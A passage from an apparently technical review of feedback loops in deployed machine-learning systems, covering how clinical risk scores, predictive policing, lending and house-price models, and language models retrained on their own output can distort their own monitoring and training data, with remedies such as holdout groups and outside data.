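Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured this effect on models that never changed. They first altered the test records of a published model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate, as if doctors had acted on its alerts. Flagged patients who had gone untreated received treatment with one probability, and treatment erased a recorded event with a second probability. As both probabilities approached 1, the measured AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24. Guessing gives 0.5, so a good model appeared to rank patients worse than chance, because the patients it ranked highest now stayed well and most of the remaining events were among those it ranked lower.

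They then simulated 100 doctors and a million patients, and repeated this 100 times, varying how strongly the doctors responded to alerts. The patients' risk depended on their condition, on factors missing from the records and on treatment. Once the share of patients receiving treatment had risen by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40 percent below its true value, and measured positive predictive value about 65 percent below. If 60 percent of alerts were correct, only 21 percent would appear to be.

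The simulation has no trigger and no retraining, so it leaves open how a replacement model would perform.

### Retraining on the treated patients

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated retraining a model on records that its own use had changed. They used records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one experiment, they divided a hospital's intensive-care records into ten equal periods and trained a model on one period to predict deaths. They simulated its use in the next period by changing some of the deaths it had correctly predicted into survivals. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the procedure through the remaining periods. After each retraining, they reset the alert threshold so that the model flagged 90 percent of recorded deaths.

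Preventing only 5 percent of the correctly predicted deaths lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 after one retraining. Specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so the model now raised alerts for almost three quarters of the survivors. The losses levelled off after two or three retrainings, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk.

The drop comes only partly from a worse model. Vaid and colleagues tested each model on data that still contained the altered records, so their figures also include the measurement error that Ansari and colleagues found in unchanged models. Vaid and colleagues also changed 1 percent of correctly predicted survivals to deaths, to represent patients whom doctors neglected because the model had rated them safe. If one patient in ten dies and specificity is 0.5, this alters as many records as preventing 5 percent of the predicted deaths, so neglect may explain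 part of the loss at the lowest treatment rate.

A model can also damage another model's training data. In another experiment by Vaid and colleagues, the hospital first used a model to prevent kidney injury and later trained a model to predict death. The second model's training data contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of them after a kidney injury. When the first model prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths no longer appeared in the records. The mortality model then had a specificity of 0.54 instead of 0.63. The team responsible for the mortality model might not know that the kidney injury model had affected its data.

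Treatment can even make a better method look worse. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives a constructed example with a crude model that has only two risk levels and a more flexible one. Without interventions, the crude model's average error is 0.124 and the flexible model's is 0.056. If doctors first act on the crude model and the team then fits the flexible model to the resulting data, the flexible model's error is 0.197. A team that compared successive versions might conclude that the upgrade had failed.

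### Whether the risk score alternates

A retrained model that underestimates risk could start a cycle in which doctors stop treating, the harm returns, and the next model raises its estimate again. Liley and colleagues illustrate the first half of this cycle with influenza. A high estimated risk leads to widespread vaccination, the risk then looks low, and a model fitted to the new data suggests vaccination is no longer necessary.

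The rest of the cycle depends on how doctors turn a score into treatment. In the sepsis example, if they treat anyone with a predicted risk above 40 percent, the flagged group's predicted risk alternates between 60 and 30 percent, for the same reason that the school's graduation predictions alternated between 0 and 1. If they instead treat the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the group still qualifies at 30 percent because everyone else's risk is only about 4 percent, so treatment continues and the prediction stays at 30 percent.

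The simulation by Vaid and colleagues is closer to the second rule. They reset the threshold after each retraining, so the model could keep flagging high-risk patients even when their scores fell. This may be why the losses levelled off instead of alternating.

Liley and colleagues prove that a score can alternate even without a cut-off. In their model, a higher score always brings more intervention, and each new score equals the risk observed under the previous one. The score has exactly one resting point. If raising the score slightly from that point lowers the observed risk by at least as much, a score that starts anywhere else never settles there and ends up alternating between two values. This limit is the same as a response coefficient of −1 in the affine model.

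In their worked example, a patient's risk depends on one fixed factor and one that doctors can change. Doctors reduce the changeable factor when the score is above 50 percent and let it rise when the score is below 50, because they are redistributing limited effort among patients. For one possible patient, whose risk before the hospital uses any score is 62 percent, their formulas reduce to

$$\rho_{k+1} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(3.58-6.16\rho_k)}},$$

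where ρ is the score as a number between 0 and 1. Successive scores are 62, 44, 71, 31, 84, 17 and 93 percent, and they eventually alternate between about 9 and 95. A score of 95 percent prompts so much care that the risk falls to 9 percent, and the next score of 9 percent leads doctors to relax until the risk is back at 95.

A monitor that tracks only averages could miss these swings. In the same example, the risk of a patient who starts at 38 percent swings in the opposite direction. If the hospital has equal numbers of both kinds of patient, the average predicted risk and the average observed risk are both 50 percent in every round. The ratio of observed to expected events then stays at 1, even though almost every individual score is badly wrong. Davis and colleagues warn that this ratio can hide errors within particular ranges of risk.

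The example uses no patient data. It assumes that each model fits the latest round perfectly and ignores earlier ones, and that the effects of past interventions have worn off. Scores settle within a few rounds for patients whose risk responds less to them. A theorem and this constructed example support the full cycle, but the losses in the simulation on hospital records levelled off.

A score that settles can still be harmful. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) consider patients whose risk of an event is 50 percent without treatment and 10 percent with it, when doctors treat in proportion to the score. A score of 30 percent can then be performatively stable, because doctors treat half of these patients and 30 percent of the whole group have the event. If the score were 50 percent, the untreated risk, doctors would treat five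 in six and only about 17 percent of the group would have the event. As in the coin-toss example, the monitor would report a mismatch only for the 50 percent score, and retraining would replace it even though it leads to fewer events.

A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient needs to know the risk without treatment, whereas a driver using the navigation service wants a travel time that includes the effect of the forecast. In the affine model, the risk without treatment is the stable signal *s*, and ordinary retraining moves the score away from *s*.

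### Predictions that hide their own errors

Self-fulfilling predictions mislead the monitor in the opposite direction, by making a bad model look accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9 percent chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital does not offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance is below 10 percent, so these patients go without it and die. A model retrained on the new records predicts a survival chance of zero. If ECMO has since improved enough to help these patients, the records would not show it.

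Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, analyse a less extreme case. The property website Zillow publishes an estimated price for each home, buyers and sellers take it into account, and Zillow retrains its algorithm on the resulting sales. Let *v* be the home's value without the algorithm's influence, *z* the estimate and α the weight that buyers and sellers give it. The expected sale price is

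$$p = (1-\alpha)v + \alpha z,$$

so the error that Zillow can measure is, on average,

$$p-z = (1-\alpha)(v-z).$$

If α is 0.15, an estimate that is $20,000 too low appears $17,000 too low. If α is 0.9, it appears only $2,000 too low. The weight α acts as a positive response coefficient, and the hidden part of the error is a standing error like the one a dead band leaves uncorrected.

Zillow also displays a range around each estimate to indicate its confidence. In Malik and Manzoor's model, smaller measured errors raise the algorithm's confidence, which leads buyers and sellers to rely on it more, and their reliance shrinks the measured errors further. At the equilibrium of this loop, people rely on the estimate completely and homes sell for exactly that amount. The algorithm's reported confidence is then at its maximum and an accuracy trigger would never fire, even though prices no longer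 have any relation to what buyers would otherwise have paid.

The housing data support the assumptions of this model but don't test its predictions, as Malik and Manzoor acknowledge. They estimate that raising a displayed estimate by $10,000 raises the sale price by about $1,500, a weight of 15 percent. They also find that when a home sells for $10,000 more, the estimates for about 25 similar homes rise by at least $2,000. At a weight of 15 percent, the measured error is only 15 percent too small. Reliance would have to grow a great deal as displayed confidence increases to cause a runaway.

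One episode is consistent with overconfidence. When Zillow updated its algorithm in June 2021, the average error fell from 4.4 to 3.4 percent, but the displayed range widened from 22.7 to 24.7 percent of the price. Malik and Manzoor suggest the old range had been too narrow, though Zillow may have had other reasons for widening it.

### Withholding the score from some patients

The most direct remedy is a holdout group, a random set of patients for whom the hospital calculates no score. Doctors treat them as they would have without the model, and the team trains and tests new models on their outcomes. In the affine model, the average outcome in this group is *s*, whatever score the other patients receive, so one full retraining recovers *s* regardless of the response coefficient. Training on this group breaks the feedback loop, so the scores cannot oscillate.

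Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculate how large the group should be. Each patient without a score has an extra expected cost *a*, because doctors allocate treatment less well. A larger group makes the next model more accurate for everyone else. If the cost of its remaining errors falls as *c*/*n* per patient, where *n* is the size of the group and *N* the size of the population, the total is roughly *an* + *cN*/*n*. This is lowest at

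$$n = \sqrt{cN/a}.$$

A hospital system four times as large needs a holdout group only twice as large. For a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, the estimated best size is about 10,300 out of 400,000 pregnancies over five years. Part of this calculation used synthetic data because the original records were not public.

The score does not affect outcomes in such a group, but they accumulate slowly. If 2.4 percent of pregnancies lead to pre-eclampsia, a holdout group of 10,300 contains about 250 cases, or roughly one a week over five years. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues would also select the group near the end of each period, so that the training data are recent. A hospital that wants to monitor the score continuously would have to spread the group over the whole period and accept somewhat older training data.

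Ansari and colleagues raise the serious ethical objection that, once doctors rely on a model and it becomes part of standard care, withholding its output may put patients at risk or unfairly reduce their care. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without a holdout group, every patient gets a less accurate score as conditions change. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the total loss from never updating, or from retraining on treated patients, grows at least in proportion to the population size *N*. With a holdout group and suitably frequent updates, it can grow only as *N*^(2/3). They accept that this argument fails where it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score. The case for a holdout group is strongest for conditions that are not life-threatening and that doctors usually recognise without the model.

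Doctors may also apply what they learn from the model to patients without a score, so Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning whole groups of doctors to work with or without the model. Withholding predictions is much less effective for a navigation service, because drivers without a forecast share the road with those who have one. Hiding the estimate for one home would not stop estimates from influencing its neighbours' sale prices.

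### Estimating what would have happened

The remedy that Ansari and colleagues propose withholds nothing. They estimate how much treatment changes patients' risk, then use the result to correct the accuracy figures. Let *q* be the share of all patients who receive treatment and *E* the average effect of treatment on their risk, before and after deployment. The model's effect on the overall rate of events is

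$$\Delta = E_{\text{after}}\,q_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}}\,q_{\text{before}},$$

and the true positive predictive value is the measured one minus Δ divided by the share of patients with an alert. In the sepsis example, treatment lowers the risk of the treated patients by 30 percentage points, and their share rises from zero to 10 percent. This gives Δ = −0.03. Since 10 percent of patients have an alert, the corrected value is 0.30 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.60, which is right.

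The corrected figures closely followed the true ones in the simulation. However, the published settings gave no weight to information that only the doctors had. Real doctors may treat the patients who look sickest, which can make a treatment appear weaker than it is. If the hospital estimated an effect of 20 points instead of 30, the corrected positive predictive value would be 50 percent. The simulation also contained no real drift, so it shows that the correction can prevent false alarms but doesn't test how quickly a monitor using the correction would detect a failing model.

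Ansari and colleagues state that the method also requires the model to predict a yes-or-no outcome once per patient and to influence doctors only through its alerts. The hospital must know the effect of treatment, and no test can rule out that an unrecorded factor has distorted its estimate of that effect. Errors in this estimate matter less if the model cannot increase the total amount of treatment. When an intensive care unit is always full, for example, alerts change who gets a bed but not how many patients do. The errors then largely cancel, provided they are the same before and after deployment.

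The same idea can stabilise retraining, even if the correction is imperfect. If the operator subtracts an estimated response of *b̂* per unit of score from each outcome, the pole under full retraining becomes *b* − *b̂*. In the example with untreated and treated risks of 50 and 10 percent, *b* is −2/3. An estimate that captures four fifths of the response leaves a pole of −0.13, and the score settles at 44 percent, much closer to the correct 50 percent than the 30 percent that uncorrected retraining gives.

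Adding treatment to the model's inputs is less reliable. Ansari and colleagues note that doctors mostly treat high-risk patients, so an ordinary model may learn that treatment is a sign of danger and raise its predictions for patients whose risk has fallen. Vaid and colleagues tried a similar input, which recorded whether doctors had acted on an earlier prediction. They also tried removing the patients whose doctors had acted. Neither method fully restored performance.

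A hospital could instead estimate the effect of treatment by comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold, who differ little except in whether they get an alert. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts this approach to models that change over time. It recommends a warm-up period before the first update, shrinking updates towards earlier values and limiting how often they occur. Small steps and cooldowns therefore also make the effect of treatment easier to measure. But the correction also needs the effect in the sickest patients, which may differ from the effect near the threshold.

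### Monitoring only the untreated patients

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, use the outcomes of patients who received only standard care. Untreated patients usually have lower risks than treated ones, so the model's overall accuracy on them would be misleading. The monitor therefore uses a form of CUSUM to compare patients with the same predicted risk over time. This works if treated and untreated patients with the same score would have fared alike without treatment, or if they differ for unrecorded reasons but the difference stays constant.

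Ansari and colleagues object that the method becomes less effective as doctors trust the model more. Simulations by Feng and colleagues support this objection for one kind of drift. The simulations compared doctors who ignored the score, doctors who treated at a rate equal to the predicted risk, and doctors who treated nearly everyone above 50 percent. Greater trust delayed the alarm substantially when the drift mainly affected high-risk patients, because few of those patients remained untreated. It made little difference when the drift affected low-risk and high-risk patients equally. In the sepsis example, where doctors treat every flagged patient, this monitor would have no information about the alerts.

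Doctors can also notice that a model is failing and start to rely on their own judgement. If this happens at the same time as the drift, the unrecorded difference between treated and untreated patients changes too. In the worst case Feng and colleagues simulated, the monitor's chance of detecting the drift fell by 30 percent.

Retraining can also delay or prevent the monitor's alarms. After a large simulated shift, continual retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 patients. After a small one, fewer than half of the runs produced an alarm, often because retraining had already corrected the model, in which case the missed alarm does no harm. In data on nausea after surgery, the monitor raised an alarm for a fixed model during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained model stayed accurate.

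Randomly assigning treatment to deal with missing outcomes can speed up or slow down the detection of drift, depending on which patients the drift affects. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared several monitors for a model that predicts readmissions. Doctors could either schedule a follow-up appointment or discharge the patient without one. Randomisation sped up detection when the drift affected patients with a follow-up, who were the smaller group in ordinary practice. It slowed detection when the drift affected patients without one, because it left fewer of them to observe.

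The same study tested a monitor that ignored the effect of treatment. It detected drift fastest when the drift affected every patient, but was one of the slowest in some other cases. It was fast partly because the measured positive predictive value had already dropped when the hospital began using the model, before any drift occurred. Among the monitors that accounted for treatment, the most sensitive checked whether predictions were too extreme in any of several patient groups. It worked about as well on ordinary records as on randomised ones, but it assumed that the records contained everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the patients' outcomes.

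## When the model selects or writes its own training data

The hospitals in these simulations could record an outcome for every patient, even where treatment had changed it. Other organisations see only some of the outcomes. A police force that patrols where a model predicts crime discovers few crimes elsewhere, and a lender never learns whether the applicants its model rejected would have repaid. In both cases the model selects its own training data by affecting which outcomes are recorded. A model can also write training data, as when developers train a language model on text generated by the previous version.

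When a model selects or writes the training data that set its target, the target changes with the model, so an error may produce no mismatch for retraining to correct. This is a second difference from a web server, whose target load is fixed.

### Patrols that follow recorded crime

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents a city with two areas and one officer as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Every day the program draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the program adds another ball of the same colour. The goal is to patrol each area in proportion to its crime.

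Suppose crime is equally common in both areas, but A has 70 percent of the balls. A then gets 70 percent of the patrols and, on average, 70 percent of the discoveries. The records would match the current split whatever it was, so early chance discoveries determine the final split. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with 100 of each, A usually ends with between 43 and 57 percent.

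When crime rates differ, the split runs away. Let *x* be B's share of patrols, and let *c*_A and *c*_B be the chances of discovering a crime on a visit. If the force retrains only on its latest records, the next share *x*′ satisfies, on average,

$$\frac{x'}{1-x'} = \frac{c_B}{c_A}\cdot\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

With chances of 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, each retraining multiplies B's odds by 1.1. If the patrols start evenly split, B has more than 90 percent of them after 24 retrainings. Noise aside, the predicted and recorded shares never differ by more than 2.4 percentage points, so a monitor with a five-point threshold would not fire.

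Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn, which keeps all its records, also eventually sends every patrol to B. But it does so extremely slowly. By the same calculation, an urn starting with 100 balls of each colour would hold more than three trillion balls before B's share reached 90 percent. The practical danger depends on how quickly the model discards old records.

Ensign and colleagues also studied PredPol, a commercial system that gives more weight to recent crimes. They imitated this weighting by removing each ball with a probability of 1 percent a day in a simulation of two areas of Oakland, California. Based on estimated drug use, the busier area should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, but its share rose towards 100 percent over 1,000 simulated days. They report similar results without removing balls, which is surprising because the calculation then gives only about 70 percent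 after 1,000 days.

Crimes that residents report provide an outside reference because they enter the records wherever the officer goes. If reports and discoveries count equally and both follow the true crime rates, B's share in the first example settles at 53.6 percent, close to the correct 52.4. But residents of some areas may report fewer crimes, which would bias the reference.

To correct this, Ensign and colleagues propose dropping each area's crime records in proportion to its share of patrols. If 90 percent of patrols go to A, the program ignores 90 percent of the crimes discovered there and 10 percent of those discovered in B. The remaining records then arrive in proportion to the true crime rates. Because this only filters the input, a police force could apply it without changing the prediction software. Ensign and colleagues tested the filter on PredPol's prediction model in 300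 simulated one-year runs. The predicted split varied widely from run to run without the filter but fluctuated around the correct split with it.

With equal crime rates and a 90–10 split of patrols, the filter discards 82 percent of all discoveries. Weighting each discovery by the inverse of the chance that its area was patrolled would keep them all. Neither method helps if an area gets no patrols, because it then produces no discoveries.

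### Errors that only rejected cases could correct

Selection can also mean that retraining corrects errors in one direction but not the other. Suppose a lender approves any group of applicants with a predicted default rate below 10 percent. If the model predicts 8 percent for a group whose true rate is 12, the lender approves the loans, sees the defaults and corrects the prediction. If it predicts 12 percent for a group whose true rate is 8, the lender approves nobody in the group, so it gets no repayment data and the error remains. Repeated retraining thus makes the lender more cautious than the true risks justify, even though the model looks accurate on approved loans. Fybish and Susnjak describe the extreme case, in which some groups disappear from the training data.

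The lender could approve some rejected applicants at random. With 500 such loans, it could estimate a default rate of 8 percent with a standard error of 1.2 points, which is enough to show that 12 percent was wrong. Random approval is a form of the deliberate probing that adaptive controllers need, but the lender would lose money on the additional defaults.

Random patrols work similarly. If the officer goes to a random area on a tenth of all days and crime rates are equal, errors in the split have a pole of 0.9 instead of 1, so each retraining removes a tenth of the error. With crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, B's predicted share then settles at 70 percent instead of rising to 100. This is still far above B's true share of 52.4 percent because most records come from patrols that the model directed. Training only on records from the random days, or weighting all the records, would remove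 this bias.

### Outcomes that imitate the prediction

When people act on a model's predictions, those predictions can determine some of the outcomes it is later trained on. Khritankov (2021), in *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems*, simulated a house-price service whose users may adopt its estimates as their prices. The service replaces old sales in its data with new ones and retrains after every 20 new sales. It tests each model on held-out sales, but some of those prices also followed earlier estimates.

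In typical runs, the accuracy measure R² rose towards 1. Most of the rise comes from users who pay exactly the estimate. If they make up a share *p* of all users, only the remaining 1 − *p* contribute any error, so the average squared error falls to 1 − *p* of its original value. At *p* = 0.7, an R² of 0.80 would rise to about 0.93, although the model would be no better at estimating what the homes are worth. The same effect could hide errors in Zillow's estimates.

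Khritankov's users do not all pay the exact estimate. Their prices scatter around it, with a spread that depends on the model's measured error and on a parameter *s*, where a low *s* means that users follow closely. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, analyse how the distribution of errors then changes. In their main case, the errors keep the shape of their original distribution *f*₀ and only change scale:

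$$f_t(x) = \psi_t\, f_0(\psi_t x).$$

The errors shrink to zero if ψ grows without limit, and spread without limit if ψ falls to zero. When the rules of the loop stay constant, ψ changes by the same factor at every step, so the spread of the errors has a pole.

In simulations with linear models and artificial data, the errors shrank when everyone followed the estimates exactly, spread when everyone followed them loosely (*s* = 3), and hardly changed when only a tenth of users followed them. An accuracy trigger would not detect the shrinking case. In the spreading case it could fire repeatedly, but retraining would not remove the scatter that users add.

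Khritankov suggests monitoring a simple baseline model during operation, since its accuracy should not improve over time. In the house-price simulation, a linear regression started out less accurate than a more flexible model but overtook it after several rounds. Such an improvement suggests that outcomes have begun to follow the predictions, although a market can also become more predictable for other reasons.

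### Refitting a model to its own samples

A model that writes all its own data can lose accuracy without anyone reacting to it. Suppose a normal distribution describes some feature of a text, such as its length. In each round, the developers draw 100 samples from the current distribution and fit the next one by maximum likelihood, which chooses the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. Because this method measures variance around the samples' own mean, the result is on average 1 percent too small:

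$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\sigma_{k+1}^2\bigr] = \left(1-\frac{1}{100}\right)\sigma_k^2.$$

After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, of the original. The median is lower, about 13 percent, because a few runs with high variance raise the average. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias in each fit, but the median still falls to about 36 percent.

The mean has a pole of 1, so nothing corrects the random error that each new fit adds. If the variance stayed fixed, the mean would wander without limit and would typically be one standard deviation from its starting point after 100 rounds. With maximum likelihood fitting, the variance shrinks, and the mean's steps shrink with it. The expected variance and the mean's average squared displacement add up to the original variance. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 37 percent of the original, and the average squared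 displacement is the other 63 percent.

This is drift and loss of variety, not hunting, because it involves no correction that could overshoot. Larger samples slow the process, and 10,000 samples a round would reduce the expected loss to 0.01 percent.

A monitor that compares each model's output with its predecessor's would probably miss the loss of variance, because the variance falls by about 1 percent a round, while an estimate from 100 samples has a standard error of 14 percent. If the monitor takes a new baseline from every release, it never compares the current model with the original. Comparing each model's output with a fixed set of human-written texts would reveal the accumulated loss, as long as human writing had not changed in the meantime.

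Real data in each training set pull the model's mean back toward the true mean. If a fraction *f* of the set is real, the mean's pole is 1 − *f*. With ten real observations in every hundred, each round therefore removes a tenth of the mean's error on average. The expected variance settles at 95 percent of its true value, and the mean typically stays within about a fifth of a standard deviation of the truth. Even with one real observation in a hundred, the expected variance settles at about two thirds of its true value.

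### Model collapse and the replies

Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety that occurs when models are repeatedly trained on generated data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that indiscriminate training on such data causes irreversible defects. Alemohammad and colleagues had earlier compared three training loops: one used only generated data, one added generated data to real data, and one received fresh real data in every round. Only the loop with fresh data avoided degradation, according to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024).

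Later studies changed the mix of training data. Bertrand and colleagues found that a training loop using both real and generated data need not collapse if the generated share is low enough. Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the data from all earlier rounds. According to *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), this limits the degradation even without new real data in every round, provided the training set keeps growing.

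The Gaussian example shows why accumulation helps. Suppose the developers start with 100 real observations, add 100 generated ones each round and always fit the model to all the data collected so far. The first generated batch makes up half of the data when it is added, the second a third and so on, so each new batch has less influence than the last. The total expected loss of variance never exceeds 1.6 percent, however many rounds are run.

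These findings are compatible because they concern different training loops. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still calls collapse inevitable when training uses only synthetic data. Training on the accumulated collection avoids collapse because the collection always contains the original observations.

### Hardt's analysis of language-model loops

Hardt analyses the same question for language models with unlimited data. For every context, the model predicts a distribution *P* over the next token, a word or part of a word. If a fraction *f* of the training data comes from a fixed real distribution *P*\* and the rest from the current model, ideal retraining gives

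$$P_{t+1} - P^* = (1-f)\,(P_t - P^*).$$

If the share of real data *f* is constant and above zero, the error therefore shrinks by the same factor each round, however small *f* is. At *f* = 0 the model does not change. The Gaussian collapse is consistent with this because it comes from fitting a limited number of samples.

The share of real data can decline from round to round and the error will still disappear in the end, as long as the shares add up to infinity over all rounds. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum is finite and half of the original error remains forever.

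Accumulating data protects against sampling noise but makes the model slow to correct an initial error or follow a change in the world. If the developers keep all data and a tenth of each addition is real, Hardt shows that after many rounds the error falls in proportion to *t*^(−0.1), where *t* is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. If they discard the old data each time, the error halves in seven rounds.

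Hardt also assumes that every relevant context stays in the data, but rare content can disappear when samples are limited. A phrase that occurs in 1 percent of texts has a 37 percent chance of being missing from a random sample of 100. If it is missing, a model fitted exactly to that sample would never produce the phrase, and only outside data could bring it back.

### When the random numbers repeat

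Some of the fastest losses of variety in experiments may come from the software that generates the text. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) repeatedly trained small language models on text the models had generated, using 2,100 texts per generation. They measured variety as the share of four-word sequences that were unique. In one model, this share fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations when the program started its random-number generator from the same seed every time. With a new seed for each generation, it was still 0.95.

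The program, vLLM, draws a random number *x* for each possible token and chooses the token with the highest ratio of probability to *x*. If all requests in a batch have the same seed, they use the same numbers at the same position in the text. A token with probability *p* then appears at that position in an average share of

$$w = e^{-x(1-p)/p}$$

of the texts. For *p* = 0.05 and a low draw of *x* = 0.02, this is 68 percent. If the next model learns that share and the same draw returns, the token appears in 99 percent. Averaged over fresh draws, the share would be *p* and nothing would grow.

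Liu and Han separated the two causes in two models:

| Seeds | Same draws across the batch | Same draws every generation | Final variety, first model | Final variety, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed seed | Yes | Yes | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| One new seed per generation | Yes | No | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| A fixed seed for each request | No | Yes | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| A new seed for each request | No | No | 0.999 | 1.000 |

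The rapid loss needed both. The favoured phrases grow steadily and do not alternate, although Liu and Han call the effect resonance. In control terms, noise that would otherwise largely average out becomes a constant push when the draws repeat. Giving every request its own seed prevents this without any real data. It does not fully repair a model that has already learned the phrases. With separate seeds, the collapsed model still began 46 percent of its texts with the phrase that had filled all of them.

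Liu and Han found the same pattern of seeds in a published pipeline for studying model collapse. In the data released for one round, three quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. This doesn't show how much the seeds contributed to that study's results, and Liu and Han did not check other studies. They ran most of their own settings only once, and the rapid loss did not occur in the two models they tested with less random word choice.

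Even with separate seeds, three of the eight models became incoherent within three generations. One produced long runs of symbols in 93 percent of its texts while its variety score stayed near 1, so a monitor that tracked only variety would have missed the failure. Measuring the texts' predictability with GPT-2, an older model outside the loop, did reveal it.

### Models that review their own work

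Developers can also filter generated data before training. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, trained four code-writing models for five rounds on 5,000 of their own programs per round. They compared no review, fixed outside checks and scores from the model itself. The outside checks tested whether a program compiled, or whether it was long enough and not too repetitive. This table gives the percentage of attempts that solved the problems of HumanEval+, a programming benchmark:

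| Model | Before | No review | Better outside check | Better self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2 | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model got worse under every policy. Song and colleagues prove that self-review becomes useless once the model gives the same score to every program it is likely to write, because the accepted programs then have the same distribution as the unfiltered ones. In the clearest case, the model's scores for its own programs rose while their correctness fell, so a monitor that relied on those scores would have reported an improvement.

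The paper concludes that stable training needs outside verification, but its results support this only in part. Self-review ended ahead of the outside checks in three of the four models, although it had the advantage of keeping the best 5,000 of 20,000 programs, while the outside checks kept the first 5,000 that passed. On another benchmark, two models did best with no review. The outside checks were also weak. In the last round for Qwen2.5-Coder, the compile check raised the share of accepted programs that ran from 33 to 90 percent, but a program can run and still give the wrong answer. Tests with known correct answers would be a fairer trial of outside verification.

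Better data selection may do more. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports stable improvement on several reasoning datasets when developers build synthetic examples around a diagnosis of the model's skills. One diagnosis used school mathematics problems with known answers, which may have brought in outside information.

### Which remedies need outside data

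Several remedies for oscillation also slow these loops. In the Gaussian example, retraining every thirteen weeks instead of weekly cuts the number of losses per year to a thirteenth, and a half step quarters the squared random error that each round adds to the mean. A dead band can stop further loss of variety by preventing retraining altogether. But none of these measures restores a lost phrase or reveals the correct split of patrols.

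Regularisation can restore them only if its reference comes from outside the retraining loop, as is also the case for strongly self-fulfilling predictions. A penalty that pulls each new model towards an early one trained on human text limits the drift, but also makes it harder for the new model to reflect later changes in the world.

Probing works when the model selects its data, because areas without patrols still have crime to discover, and rejected applicants would still repay or default if given loans. The operator can observe these outcomes at a cost. When the model writes the data, generating more text only gives developers more information about the model, so they need to add human writing, test results or other evidence that the model did not produce.

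Developers also have to distinguish human-written data from generated text. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier studies of collapse give no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection contains generated text. Suppose developers believe that a tenth of their data is human-written, but the model generated half of that tenth. The pole is then 0.95 instead of 0.90, and an error takes about fourteen rounds to halve instead of seven.

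## What deployed systems show

The published accounts of live retraining loops differ in who monitors the model, what starts an update, how long the loop takes and how much each update changes the data that follow.

### One turn of a MAPE loop at NVIDIA

NVIDIA runs an internal assistant, NVInfo, which answers employees' questions about subjects such as holidays, company policies and the cafeteria menu. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes the explicit MAPE (monitor, analyse, plan, execute) loop that the company built around it. A language model called the router sends each question to one of seven specialised components. Employees rate the answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and engineers trace bad answers to the component responsible. They then fine-tune a replacement by training an existing model further on examples of the task.

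In the first three months, employees gave 1,224 ratings, of which 495 were negative. The team traced 26 of the 495 to the router, which had, for instance, sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. Another 3 percent or so came from the step that rewords a question before the search.

The replacement router is faster and cheaper to run, with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion and a response time of 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26. Its accuracy on the test set is still 96 percent, so the figures don't show that the update reduced the errors that prompted it. The new rewording model scored 77.5 percent, up from 73.8, on artificial examples that the team had generated from only four real errors. NVIDIA released the replacements in stages, and Shukla and colleagues recommend starting with a small group of users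 and being able to restore the previous version.

The team used a language model to look for routing mistakes, but only 32 of the 140 decisions it flagged were wrong. People therefore had to check the flagged decisions as well as approve the result. A fully automatic loop would have trained the new router on 108 false corrections.

The 32 corrections joined 729 other examples. There were also 729 positive ratings, so the new router probably learned mostly from the old router's choices that users had liked. Mistakes that nobody noticed would then carry over. Apart from that, the router has little influence on its own target. A better router changes the answers and the ratings, but a question about vacation days belongs with company policies whichever model is running. The response coefficient for routing is therefore close to zero, and even full retraining should be stable.

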